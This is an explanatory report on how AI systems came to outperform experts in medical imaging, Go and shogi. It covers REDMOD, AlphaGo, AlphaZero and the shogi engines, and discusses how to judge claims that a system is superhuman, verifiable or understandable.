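# When AI outperforms experts in medicine, Go and shogi, and gives answers people cannot follow

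## What it means for a machine to surpass experts

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now beat the strongest human players at Go and shogi, two board games with long professional traditions in East Asia, and outscore physicians in many tests of diagnosis. The systems learned most of this skill from examples or practice rather than from rules written by engineers, so they can produce a good answer without giving a reason that an expert would recognise. A radiologist or professional player then has to decide what to do with the answer, and that decision depends largely on what "better than the experts" means.

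In Go, two players place stones on a grid and try to surround more of it than the opponent. Corners take the fewest stones to surround, and players often claim one loosely, with a stone on the fourth line from each edge. The opponent can invade underneath that stone, at the point three lines in from both edges (the "3-3 point"). Professionals had long considered this a mistake early in the game, because the invader gets a small safe corner while the other player gets a wall of stones facing the rest of the board. AlphaGo, a program from the London company DeepMind, invaded early anyway. In AGA E-Journal's *AlphaGo-AlphaGo Game 3* (2017), Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank, recalled two such games in a series of 60 and called them shocking. In a later series of 50 games that AlphaGo played against itself, he counted the early invasion about 40 times. *Innovations of AlphaGo*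 (Baker and Fan, 2017) later explained that AlphaGo left out several exchanges from the textbook sequence. Without them the corner is a little less secure, but the invader concedes only moderate influence over the rest of the board and can still finish the sequence later.

The medical case concerns pancreatic cancer, which doctors usually find too late to cure. Researchers at the Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, built a program called REDMOD to look for it on CT scans, which are cross-sectional X-ray images. They gathered scans from 219 people whom radiologists had judged free of disease but who later developed the cancer, and from 1,243 similar people who had not developed it up to three years later, BMJ Group reported in April 2026. On the scans kept aside for testing, REDMOD flagged 73% of the future cancers, a median of 475 days before diagnosis. Two specialist radiologists who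 read the scans blind caught 39%. Experts could not see a mass in these cancers even when they looked again, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI model flags pancreatic cancer on CT*. REDMOD measures hundreds of features of tissue texture, according to the Mayo Clinic, and a radiologist who receives its warning may see nothing in the image that explains it.

### Four claims in one

In both cases, people may say that the machine is better than the experts. This can mean any of four things, each of which needs its own evidence: the machine scores higher on average, its answer in a particular case is right, someone can verify that answer, or someone can understand it.

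In this report, a system is superhuman if it does better than the best humans on average across many cases, by a stated measure and under stated conditions. The qualifications matter because the result can depend on the measure. REDMOD found more cancers than the radiologists did, but in some comparisons the radiologists were better at correctly identifying people without cancer, as GI & Hepatology News noted. Which did better overall in those comparisons depends on how many false alarms one extra detected cancer is worth.

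A system's average accuracy does not establish whether a particular answer is correct. REDMOD, for example, missed 27% of the cancers in its own test. One correct answer is also poor evidence of average accuracy. The Hangzhou government (2026) publicised the case of a man whose chest CT had looked normal until an AI system reviewing the scan picked out a shadow on his pancreas. Further tests were needed to confirm a tumour, and the case does not show how many other people were contacted because of false alarms. The same problem arises in Go. AlphaGo won games in which it invaded early, but a win shows only that its moves were good enough taken together. *A new perspective on the star point and the implications thereof*, the European Go Federation's analysis of professional games, left open whether the early invasion was the best choice or just another playable one.

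Verifying an answer means establishing that it is right, whether or not anyone understands why. In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) trained a network on photographs of the back of the eye from 84,743 people. It then gave the correct sex for 86.5% of new photographs from the same collection. Retina specialists cannot readily do this, and they do not know what the network detects, but its answers are easy to check against patients' records. The same check showed that, on photographs from a London eye hospital, the network was right 85.4% of the time when the fovea, the centre of sharp vision, was healthy, but only 69.4% when it was diseased. People can therefore learn a good deal about when to trust a system without learning how it works.

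To understand an answer, a person also needs a reason they can state and use on the next case. The Responsible Intelligent Systems project at Utrecht University doubted that AlphaGo offered any. Its *AlphaGo knows how to play Go extremely well now or does it* (2017) argues that human knowledge of Go is largely explicit, because players discuss it and write it down, whereas the program's knowledge is implicit and people can get at it only by playing against the program. This overstates the problem, since Baker and Fan worked out a usable reason for the 3-3 invasion from the moves themselves, and *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes newer models that explain their decisions in English. But the complaint still applies to much of medicine. After five AI programs beat a standard risk model at predicting breast cancer from mammograms, the study's lead author could say only that "something in mammograms"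 made it possible, in the words of a press release from RSNA, the North American radiologists' society.

Understanding does not guarantee correctness either. Professionals had a clear, teachable reason why the early 3-3 invasion was bad.

### Go and shogi

A Go board has 19 lines each way, which makes 361 intersections. Black and White take turns placing a stone on an empty intersection, and stones do not move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points directly next to it are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points is permanently safe, because the opponent would have to fill both at once. The ko rule stops players from capturing and recapturing the same stone forever. The game ends when both players pass, and whoever controls more of the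 board wins, after White receives a few points for moving second. The hard part is deciding where the next stone is worth most. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) describes a constant choice between adding a stone to a weak group, leaving it alone to play elsewhere, and sacrificing it for influence over the wider board.

Shogi is closer to chess. Each player starts with 20 pieces of eight types on a board of nine by nine squares and tries to trap the enemy king. Most pieces gain new powers when they reach the three rows farthest from their owner. Unlike in chess, players keep the pieces they capture and, instead of moving, may "drop" one onto almost any empty square as their own. Igami (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation*, explains that this makes shogi hard for computers because the possibilities stay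 numerous to the end, whereas in chess they shrink as pieces leave the board. He puts the number of possible positions at roughly 10^47 for chess, 10^71 for shogi and 10^171 for Go. All three games are finite, so in principle one could find perfect play by working backwards from every final position, but no computer can come near doing this. Programs and people both have to judge positions that they cannot play out to the end.

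### Learning from examples, and looking ahead

A neural network is a large calculation made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its input numbers by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a simple function whose graph is not a straight line. The network's inputs might describe the pixels of a scan or the stones on a board, and its output might be the probability of cancer or of winning. The weights start out random, so the output is useless at first. In training, the computer runs an example with a known answer through the network, measures the error, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the error, and adjusts all the weights accordingly. It repeats this with thousands or millions of examples. The developers then test the network on examples it was not trained on.

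Nobody has to tell the network which features matter, unlike with older programs. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer of the 1990s, evaluated positions using 8,150 numbers, and according to Igami, its builders adjusted these by hand with advice from grandmasters. Each number had a meaning that a person could understand, which is rarely true of the weights in a trained network.

AlphaGo used two kinds of network, outlined in DeepMind's *AlphaGo*. A policy network estimates the probability that each possible move is worth playing, and a value network estimates the chance of winning from a position. The program learned first from thousands of expert games, then by playing against versions of itself (self-play).

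A network's output is something like a first impression, which tree search tests by looking ahead through possible moves, the replies to them, and so on. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, traces the combination of search with a scoring function back to the earliest chess programs. For decades, designers had these programs try every move, since one that looks harmless may conceal a deep attack. This is impractical in Go, where about 250 legal moves a turn produce about four billion lines of play just four moves ahead. Monte Carlo tree search, which changed the field in 2006, samples lines of play instead. The program follows a promising line from the current position until it reaches a new one, estimates who is winning there, and uses that estimate to update the average score of every move along the way. The next pass favours moves with good averages, but makes some allowance for moves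 it has hardly tried. After thousands of passes, the program normally plays the move it has explored most. Go players call the number of positions a program examines in this way before it moves "visits", and more visits generally mean stronger play. In AlphaGo, the policy network guided which moves the search explored, and the value network evaluated the positions it reached. Search can therefore lead a program to play a move that looks unlikely at first, such as AlphaGo's move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which DeepMind rated a 1 in 10,000 chance.

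Go programs, shogi programs and image readers such as REDMOD are narrow AI, meaning they can do only the one kind of task they were built or trained for. The recent systems that diagnose from a whole written case instead use general language models, which are networks trained on huge amounts of text. The same model that suggests a diagnosis can also draft a letter or write software. It answers in sentences, often with reasons, while a narrow system typically gives a move or a score.

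### Measuring who is better

Game players measure strength with Elo ratings. If one player's rating exceeds another's by d points, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(-d/400))

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. Suppose a program stands 200 points above a professional. Then 10^(-200/400) is about 0.32, and 1 divided by 1.32 is about 0.76, so the program should take about 76 points from 100 games. A lead of 400 points raises the expected score to 0.91. Ratings rise and fall with results, so they mean most among opponents who actually play one another, and a program that has met only other programs has no firm place on the human scale. A rating is also purely an average. It gives no hint of which positions the program misjudges.

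Diagnosis needs at least two numbers, because a test can fail in two ways. Imagine 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have a certain disease:

| | Test flags | Test clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has the disease | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Does not have it | 90 | 810 | 900 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test clears, here 810 of 900, or 90%. A developer can usually increase one, while reducing the other, by changing the score at which the program raises an alarm. A flagged patient most wants to know the chance of really being ill, which neither number gives. In the table that chance is 80 out of 170, a little under half, and it falls steeply when the disease is rare. REDMOD had a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 81.1%. Among 1,000 people of whom 10 had a hidden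 pancreatic cancer, a program with those rates would flag about 7 of the 10 and about 187 healthy people, so only about one alarm in 27 would be real. The REDMOD test set had a far higher share of future cancers than this example, and a higher share than a clinic would see even among high-risk patients.

Filling in such a table requires knowing who is ill. The reference standard is whatever a study counts as the true diagnosis, such as a biopsy result or the patient's later course. The REDMOD study used the later course, which was either a diagnosis of pancreatic cancer or up to three years without one. It would therefore record a person whose cancer surfaced in the fourth year as healthy, and count a correct warning about that person as a false alarm.

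The difficulty of judging whether a program has surpassed experts largely disappears in board games. The rules are fixed, both players see the whole position, and the winner is clear. A program can also play millions of games against itself and learn each result immediately. In medicine, information is incomplete, and outcomes are slow, noisy and sometimes absent. One AI program, for example, looks for signs of atrial fibrillation, an intermittent irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes, in recordings made while the heart is beating normally. *How AI drives innovation in cardiovascular medicine* summarises a trial in which about 1,000 patients wore heart monitors for up to 30 days to test the program. The monitors detected the condition in 48 of the 633 patients the program had rated high-risk (7.6%) and 6 of the 370 it had rated low-risk (1.6%). The program was clearly detecting a real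 difference between the groups. But the other 585 high-risk patients may have been false alarms, or they may have had the condition without an episode during monitoring, and the trial could not show which. Treatment makes outcomes even harder to interpret. If a doctor acts on a warning and the patient stays well, the treatment may have worked or there may have been nothing to treat.

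## Measuring a Go program against professionals

Between October 2015 and May 2017, three successive versions of AlphaGo played 78 games against individual professionals and lost three. This record is weaker evidence than it looks, because 60 of those were fast games played online, and the formal matches against Lee Sedol and Ke Jie, two of the strongest players in the world, lasted only five and three games.

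### How AlphaGo chose a move

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe the version that played first. They trained a policy network on about 28 million positions from games between strong amateurs on KGS, an internet Go server. In each position, training raised the probability the network gave to the human's move. The best network picked the human's move 57% of the time in games not used for training, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier program. At this stage it had learned which moves strong amateurs tend to play, and those are not always the moves most likely to win.

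Next, a copy of the network played against randomly chosen earlier versions of itself. Training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. After a day of this training on 50 graphics processors, the copy beat the original in more than 80% of games.

The team then had the improved network play about 30 million games against itself, took one position from each, and trained the value network to predict who would win. An earlier attempt had used every position from the human games. Because neighbouring positions differ by only one stone and share the same result, the network memorised how particular games had ended, and its error on new games was about twice its error on the games it had trained on (0.37 against 0.19). With one position per game, the two errors were nearly equal.

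During a game, the search has to decide again and again which move to examine next. It takes the one with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to that move)

Q is the average evaluation of the positions that the search has reached through that move. It runs from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so a Q of 0.20 means a 60% chance of winning. P is the probability that the policy network gave the move before the search looked ahead. The total is the number of visits to all the moves available in the position. The constant c sets how much the program explores, and DeepMind used 5 against Fan Hui. The term after the plus sign is a bonus for moves that look plausible but that the search has hardly tried. It shrinks whenever the search tries the move and slowly grows while the search tries other moves.

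Suppose, with invented numbers, that a position has only three legal moves and the search has made 100 visits, so that the square root is 10:

| Move | P | Visits | Q | Bonus | Q + bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 66 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.35 | 30 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| C | 0.05 | 4 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The search tries C next, although the policy network gave it only a 5% chance, because the first four visits went well. It follows C to a new position and evaluates it in two ways. The value network gives an estimate, and a cruder move-picker, about 1,500 times faster than the policy network, plays the game out to the end. AlphaGo averages the two results. If the average is −0.50, the Q of C falls from 0.30 to (4 × 0.30 − 0.50) / 5 = 0.14, its total drops to about 0.56, and the next visit goes to A. If AlphaGo had to move now, it would play A, because it picks the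 most visited move rather than the one with the highest average, which may rest on a few lucky visits.

The search took P, the prior probability of each move, from the network trained to imitate people, even though the self-play network was the stronger player. Silver and colleagues suggest that people consider several promising moves, whereas self-play trained the network to concentrate on one. Search also contributed a great deal to the program's strength. The policy network alone rated 1,517 on DeepMind's Elo scale, and the full program on a single machine rated 2,890.

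### The games against professionals

In formal Go, a player whose main time has run out must make each further move within a fixed period, and loses a period by overrunning it. The conditions varied widely from match to match:

| Dates | Opponent | Time for each player | AlphaGo's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–9 October 2015 | Fan Hui, formal games | 1 hour, then three periods of 30 seconds | 5–0 |
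| 5–9 October 2015 | Fan Hui, informal games | Three periods of 30 seconds | 3–2 |
| 9–15 March 2016 | Lee Sedol | 2 hours, then three periods of 60 seconds | 4–1 |
| 29 December 2016 – 4 January 2017 | Leading professionals, online | Mostly three periods of 20 or 30 seconds, plus a minute in later games | 60–0 |
| 23–27 May 2017 | Ke Jie | 3 hours, then five periods of 60 seconds | 3–0 |

Fan Hui had won the European championship three years running, but he held the second-lowest of nine professional ranks. He chose the time limits and agreed beforehand that only the formal games would count. DeepMind kept the result quiet until January 2016. Many players then explained it away, according to Go Magic's *Lee Sedol vs. AlphaGo What Really Happened in the Match*. Some thought Fan's play had weakened because he competed mainly in Europe.

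Lee Sedol held the top rank and had won 18 international titles. Before the match, he wondered only whether he would win 5–0 or 4–1. In *8 years later*, Lee (2024) admits that he had expected an easy victory and had thought the match was a casual experiment.

At the end of 2016 an account called Magister, soon renamed Master, began winning ten games a day against professionals on an Asian Go server. Its opponents included many world champions. Park Junghwan of South Korea lost to it five times and Ke Jie of China three times. Gu Li, another leading Chinese player, offered 100,000 yuan to the first person to beat it, but nobody did. DeepMind confirmed on 4 January 2017 that the account belonged to a new version of AlphaGo. AlphaGo also won the two games in which its human operator accidentally entered the wrong move.

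Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player since late 2014, then played the Master version in a formal match in Wuzhen, China. He lost the first game by half a point, the smallest possible margin. The game was less close than that margin suggests, because AlphaGo maximises its chance of winning, not its lead. It would choose a 99% chance of winning by a point and a half over an 80% chance of winning by 20 points. A narrow loss to it is therefore poor evidence that the players were nearly equal.

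### Moves 37 and 78

On 10 March 2016, in the second game against Lee, AlphaGo answered a stone on the fourth line from the right-hand edge by playing diagonally above it, on the fifth. Players call this a shoulder hit and use it to press a stone down towards the edge, where it can surround little territory. Played on the fifth line, it leaves the opponent an unusually wide strip of territory, which professionals thought far too generous. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that commentators first took the move for a mistake. Redmond, who was commentating in English, called it creative and unique. Lee took an unusually long time to reply. In remarks that DeepMind quotes, he said that he had regarded AlphaGo as a machine that merely calculated probabilities, and that this move changed his mind.

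The famous 1 in 10,000 for move 37 is the kind of probability that the formula uses as P. It came from a network trained on human games, so it estimates how often a strong human would play there, not how good AlphaGo judged the move to be. The formula also explains how the search can reach such an unlikely move. Suppose the leading alternative has settled at a total of 0.10, and untried moves start with a Q of 0. With c at 5, a move whose P is 0.0001 gets its first visit when 5 × 0.0001 × √(total visits) exceeds 0.10, which happens after 40,000 visits. If that visit gives a good result, the move's Q rises sharply and the search returns to it immediately.

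It is harder to say how good move 37 was. In Go Magic's account, the stone linked distant parts of the board and supported several weak groups at once. Hassabis calls it decisive because about 100 moves later it was in exactly the right place to help AlphaGo. But An Younggil, a professional who reviewed the game at the time, thought Lee's reply was exquisite and believed that control changed hands several times before the endgame. If he was right, move 37 did not settle the game. Showing that it was the best move available would require comparing it with the alternatives using a stronger program, and Hassabis offers no such comparison. The commentators' first reaction was probably too harsh, but that does not show that an ordinary move would have been worse.

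Three days later Lee was down 0–3 and had already lost the match. In the fourth game AlphaGo had built a large area of influence at the top of the board and, by Go Magic's estimate, led by about ten points. With move 78 Lee played into a position that looked sealed, and the stone exposed several latent weaknesses at once. Nobody in the commentary room could explain it. AlphaGo replied badly, made a string of further errors and resigned at move 180. DeepMind puts the move's probability at 1 in 10,000, the same as move 37's, and notes that it was nicknamed "God's Touch".

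According to Go Magic, stronger programs have since shown that Lee's move should not have worked, because AlphaGo was still comfortably ahead after it and needed only to answer correctly. Lee had found an excellent practical chance against that version.

The low probability helps explain why AlphaGo was unprepared for the move. The search uses the same formula for the opponent's replies as for AlphaGo's own moves, so it would have spent almost no visits on this reply while choosing AlphaGo's earlier moves. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because AlphaGo still chose the wrong answer once the stone was on the board and it could search from the actual position.

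### What the scores can establish

If Lee and AlphaGo had been equally strong, AlphaGo would still have had a 19% chance (6 in 32) of winning at least four of their five games. An equal opponent would have a 1 in 8 chance of beating Ke Jie in all three games. A 5–0 win over Fan Hui is less likely between equals, at 1 in 32, but he was not among the best players in the world, so beating him could not show that a program was superhuman.

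The online games are much stronger evidence. Even if the professionals had had a 5% chance in every game, a deficit of about 500 Elo points, they would have had a 95% chance of winning at least one of the 60. (This treats the games as independent, which is not quite true when one player plays five of them.) Most of these players had only 20 or 30 seconds a move. It is not obvious which side this favours, because people need time to work out a complicated fight, but a program also searches less in that time. Fan Hui won two of his five fast games and none of his five slow ones. That may well be chance, since two wins scattered at random among ten games would both land in the fast five 22% of the time. Ke Jie's match is more useful here, because he had three hours and lost every game.

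Lee could also fairly have complained that he had little chance to learn AlphaGo's style. He prepared by studying its games against Fan Hui, but these were a poor guide because DeepMind had trained the program intensively in the months between the two matches. Five games then gave him little time to find its weaknesses. Ke Jie was better prepared. He had lost to Master three times, had known beforehand that it was a version of AlphaGo, and had more than four months to study its 60 online games, but he still lost. His defeat does not rule out a weakness that takes longer to find, and researchers have since trained programs that beat a strong Go engine by steering it into positions it misjudges.

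Hardware is part of the conditions too. Against Fan Hui, AlphaGo ran on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 graphics processors. This distributed version was rated 3,140, 250 points higher than the same program on one machine. The ratings relied on the match results to compare AlphaGo with people, so they were not an independent check on those results. DeepMind fixed its scale by giving Fan his existing rating of 2,908, and only his ten games against AlphaGo connected him to the programs on that scale. AlphaGo won eight of the ten. Its 232-point lead predicts a score of 79%, but this prediction could hardly have come out very differently, since the lead was calculated from the same games.

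An older way to measure strength in Go is to give the weaker player extra stones at the start. Before AlphaGo, the best programs, Zen and Crazy Stone, had beaten top-ranked professionals only when they received several stones. Zen still received three when it beat the veteran champion Kobayashi Koichi on 23 March 2016, eight days after Lee's last game. In tests by Silver and colleagues, AlphaGo gave each of these programs four stones and won 77% of games against Crazy Stone and 86% against Zen. Together, these results suggest that AlphaGo was already at least close to top professional strength, but they do not prove it, because one program may be unusually good at exploiting another's particular weaknesses. DeepMind later rated Master three stones stronger than the version that beat Lee, and explained that this advantage did not carry over to games against top human players. Games in which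 professionals receive stones from a program would measure the gap more directly.

### AlphaGo Zero and the stronger engines

Better evidence came in October 2017 from a program that had never seen a human game. Google DeepMind (2017) gave a practical reason for building it, namely that human knowledge can be too expensive, too unreliable or simply unavailable. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how AlphaGo Zero learned. A single network gives both the move probabilities and the estimate of who will win. It starts from random play. For every move in self-play it makes a search of 1,600 visits, and the search usually favours better moves than the network does unaided. Training then pulls the network towards the search by reducing

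(z − v)² − Σ π log p

where v is the network's prediction of the result and z is the actual result, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. For each move, p is the network's probability and π is the probability derived from the share of visits that the search gave it. The sum runs over all moves, and a small extra penalty keeps the weights from growing too large. The first part corrects the network's judgement of positions, and the second its choice of moves. A better network makes the next search stronger, which provides better targets for the next round of training.

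After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was outplaying the version that had beaten Lee. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games, it played that exact version under the time limits of the Seoul match and won 100–0, using four of Google's specialised chips to its opponent's 48. A larger network then trained for 40 days on 29 million games.

Silver and colleagues also trained a network identical to the self-taught one on human games. It predicted 54.3% of professionals' moves correctly, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day of starting to learn. Agreement with experts was no longer a good measure of skill for a program this strong.

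The 40-day version earned a rating of 5,185, and Master 4,858, in a tournament with five seconds for each move. The difference is 327 points, so the formula predicts

1 / (1 + 10^(−327/400)) = 0.87

or 87 points from 100 games. The two programs also played a separate match of 100 games with two hours on each clock, and AlphaGo Zero won 89. Chance alone would move such a score by three or four games in either direction, so the prediction held up well, and it did so at a far slower pace of play than the one that produced the ratings.

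That success supports the 327-point gap between the programs, but not the position of either one on the human scale. Ratings drift upwards when programs mostly play closely related programs, and Silver and colleagues acknowledge that AlphaGo's would have been unrealistically high if based only on games between programs. They included the results against Fan Hui and Lee to limit this inflation, so any comparison between the 5,185 rating and human ratings depends on two short matches. The tournament also included the network playing without looking ahead. It was rated 3,055, not far below the 3,144 of the full program that had beaten Fan Hui.

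The 100–0 result is better evidence than the rating of how AlphaGo compares with people. Even if Lee was really the equal of the version he lost to and was just unlucky, a successor beat that version 100 times in a row at the same slow pace. Strength against one opponent does not always carry over to another, but luck in a five-game match cannot close a gap that large. Together with Master's 60 wins and Ke Jie's defeat, the result justifies calling the 2017 versions of AlphaGo superhuman in even games, at both fast and slow time limits. The evidence is good but less secure for the version that beat Lee, and there is hardly any for the October 2015 version. According to Go Magic, later engines have found clear errors in the 2015 version's games against Fan Hui, and stretches of the middle game in which Fan played better. In the first game in Seoul, commentators thought Lee was comfortable,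 but modern analysis shows that AlphaGo was ahead from very early on.

### Go programs in 2026

DeepMind later generalised the method in AlphaZero, which also learned chess and shogi. It never released AlphaGo for public use, but it published enough for others to rebuild the approach, and several superhuman Go programs now exist. KataGo, a free, open-source engine, matters most to researchers and professionals. David Wu, an American programmer, first released it in February 2019, after training it on computers belonging to his employer, the trading firm Jane Street. Volunteers' computers now play games of KataGo against itself and upload them to a central server, which uses some games to train new networks and others to rate those networks. The project was still issuing new versions in August 2026.

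According to Go Magic, the differences between engines at this level hardly matter to a human opponent. Lee retired in November 2019 and described AI as "an entity that cannot be defeated". Most players now use KataGo more to judge their moves than to play against. A professional can load a finished game and see how each move changed the estimated chance of winning and the expected margin in points, and which continuation the search selected. If a move lost four points, the screen shows the loss and a better sequence, but the player still has to work out why.

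## Shogi programs and the professionals they beat

In March 2013 a program beat an active shogi professional in a public game for the first time, 16 years after Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. In 2017 a program won both games of a match against the reigning Meijin, the holder of one of shogi's two most prestigious titles. Professionals have worked alongside stronger programs ever since, and their game records show in some detail what they copied from them and what they ignored.

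### How Bonanza learned from professionals

Much of the delay came from the rule that lets players drop captured pieces back onto the board. Igami adds that four of the eight types of shogi piece move only one square at a time, compared with two of the six in chess. A slow piece is useful only if it is near where the player needs it, so the exact arrangement of the pieces matters more than in chess, and counting material is a poorer guide. Hand-set weights, which had been enough for Deep Blue, never took shogi programs beyond amateur level.

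In *人工知能について思うこと* ("Thoughts on artificial intelligence"), a January 2018 lecture, Kimura (木村), who had been a professional for 20 years, recalls that by 2005 those programs were already better than people at checkmate problems, which have a definite answer. But they played laughably bad moves in the opening and middle game, and often fell too far behind to attack the king at all.

Kunihito Hoki, a chemist at the University of Toronto, wrote Bonanza in his spare time in 2005, and it won the world computer shogi championship the next year. It scores a position by adding up weights for arrangements of three pieces, at least one of them a king. There are 50 million such weights. Hoki could not set them by hand, so he fitted them to the records of 50,000 official professional games. For each position in the records, the program looks ahead from every legal move and gives the move a value V. Igami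 describes the fitting as a statistical model in which

probability of a move = e^V / (sum of e^V over all legal moves)

and training adjusts the weights to make the professionals' actual moves as probable as possible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three legal moves have values of 1.0, 0.5 and 0, and the professional chose the second. The model gave that move a probability of 1.65 / (2.72 + 1.65 + 1.00) = 0.31. Training then raises the weights of the arrangements it leads to and lowers those that favoured the first move.

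The games supplied only about five million positions, a tenth of the number of weights, so Hoki added restrictions that left fewer weights free to vary. He also tried including amateur games from the internet, but they made the program weaker.

Hoki published his code, and most later programs used his method. Issei Yamamoto named his own program Ponanza in tribute. From 2014 Ponanza also played against itself to look for better weights than the professionals' games could provide. Developers often could not predict what a change would do. One told Kimura that an improvement in one place frequently caused unexpected damage elsewhere, and that shogi was useful for research because wins and losses showed the overall effect.

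### The matches

In September 2005 a program called TACOS outplayed a professional for most of a game without a handicap, before losing in the endgame. Kunio Yonenaga, president of the Japan Shogi Association, then banned professionals from playing programs in public without permission. According to Kimura, he wanted to protect the profession's reputation and to save such games for large sponsored events. Partly as a result, the record is short:

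| Date | Professional | Program | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Akira Watanabe, holder of the Ryuo title | Bonanza | Watanabe won |
| 2012 | Kunio Yonenaga, retired | Bonkras | Program won |
| March 2013 | Shinichi Sato | Ponanza | Program won |
| April 2013 | Hiroyuki Miura | GPS Shogi | Program won |
| 2016 | Takayuki Yamasaki | Ponanza | Program won 2–0 |
| 2017 | Amahiko Sato, the reigning Meijin | Ponanza | Program won 2–0 |

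Watanabe's game was close until Bonanza made a mistake in the endgame. Watanabe later said he regretted accepting the match because he had felt a real risk of losing.

Yonenaga had won 19 titles but had retired in 2003. He practised against the program for about as long as an active professional would have, looking for habits and weaknesses. He opened with a strange king move, but lost. The move was apparently meant to depart from the game records the program had learned from and to block the position, because some programs of the time shuffled their pieces aimlessly when they could not make progress. Kimura thought the game was weak evidence of how strong programs were, given Yonenaga's long retirement and the peculiar opening.

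In 2013 five active professionals played one game each against five programs, which won three, lost one and drew one. The Japan Times reported that Shinichi Sato was ahead until the middle of his game and then began to make mistakes. Miura, another of the five, belonged to the top class of the professional league, which has only ten players. His opponent had won the previous year's computer championship on about 800 linked machines, examining some 280 million moves a second. The five professionals had volunteered or been recommended, so they were not simply the best players available. Kimura did not take part because preparing properly for a program would have taken time he needed for tournaments.

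Experts disagreed about what the 2013 result meant. Kimura considered the two sides about equal. Hiroyuki Iida, who had given up professional play for AI research, told an audience in 2014 that a program could beat a professional even if it started without its rook, the strongest piece. Kimura found this hard to believe at the time and suspected the truth was somewhere between the two views.

From 2016 the professionals held a tournament to choose their representative, who played two games against the computer champion. Yonenaga had three hours for his game, but for the Meijin's games in 2017 the organisers chose five hours, followed by a minute a move, because they thought three hours slightly too short for a person and six too tiring. Kimura agreed that this was enough for a professional to play at full strength, and called the result bitter but impossible to dispute. He also said that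 a professional who expects public humiliation may play too cautiously, whatever the time limit.

Ponanza's two wins over the Meijin are weak evidence by themselves, since an equal opponent would win both games a quarter of the time. But Ponanza won all seven of its games in these events between 2013 and 2017, which an equal would do only once in 128 attempts. Later programs are stronger still. Tatsuya Sugimura, who develops one called Suisho, reports that it wins over 99% of its games against that version of Ponanza (Tsuji and Sugimura, 2022, in *Shogi*, a collection of short essays), which corresponds to a lead of about 800 Elo points. Even if the Meijin was Ponanza's equal and lost twice by bad luck, a gap that size is enough to call the programs of the 2020s superhuman.

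### AlphaZero against Elmo

A newcomer called Elmo won the May 2017 computer championship without losing a game, beating an improved Ponanza in the last round. DeepMind then tested AlphaZero, a general version of its self-taught Go program, against Elmo. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero overtook Elmo after less than two hours of training, with 5,000 of Google's specialised chips generating the practice games. In a 100-game match against Elmo, AlphaZero won 90, drew two and lost eight.

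Both programs had a fixed minute for every move. The chess program Stockfish had lost to AlphaZero under the same conditions, and Tord Romstad, one of its original developers, objected that his team had put great effort into programming it to decide when to use extra time. The Register's *Checkmate* (2017) called the fixed minute and the underpowered opponents convenient for DeepMind, and pointed out that nobody could reproduce the results without AlphaZero's code. Elmo also had only one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already examined.

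A year later, DeepMind published the results of a second match in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues. Each program now had three hours for the game plus 15 seconds a move, which it could divide freely among its moves. AlphaZero won 91.2% of the games, which implies a lead of at least 400 Elo points. It also won easily at the championship's much faster pace, and against another strong program.

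This dealt with the complaint about time. The complaint about hardware is harder to settle because Elmo ran on 44 ordinary processor cores and AlphaZero mainly on four of Google's chips, which are not directly comparable. ChessBase's *The full AlphaZero paper is published at long last* (2018) described one of those chips as roughly equivalent to a graphics card costing $1,200. The games in which AlphaZero had a hundredth of Elmo's thinking time are more useful evidence, because it still won 46% of them. Even if its hardware had given it a hundredfold advantage, the two would have been about level without it. DeepMind only partly met the complaint about reproducibility, since it released 100 of the shogi games and an outline of the code, but not the program.

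None of these games involved a person, so the evidence that AlphaZero is superhuman at shogi is indirect. AlphaZero beat Elmo, which had beaten Ponanza, which had beaten the Meijin. The margins are large enough to make the inference reasonable.

The published games puzzled good players. One enthusiast quoted by ChessBase found them "utterly impenetrable", because AlphaZero ignored known openings and sometimes moved its king to the middle of the board. Yoshiharu Habu, the first player to hold all seven major titles that then existed, chose ten of the games for publication. He says in *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018) that such king moves go against shogi theory and look dangerous to a human, but that AlphaZero stays in control.

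### What an evaluation number leaves out

Professionals now usually see a program's evaluation of a position as a number beside it. Shiba and Noda (芝 and 野田), in *将棋AIの進化と最前線* ("The evolution and front line of shogi AI"), define this number as a measure of how far the first or second player is ahead. The engine shows it along with a recommended move. In Kimura's example, a pawn is worth about 150 points, so a lead of 900 is like being six pawns up, and 9,999 means a forced checkmate. The scale varies between engines.

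The number helps spectators who could not otherwise tell who is winning, and newspapers display it in their online broadcasts. Commentators found it uncomfortable at first. Kimura describes how unpleasant it was to give an opinion and then hear that the software's evaluation was different. This became easier after the Meijin lost, because nobody expected commentators to match the engine any more. Some viewers now complain that the number spoils a tense game, and would rather hear what a person thinks.

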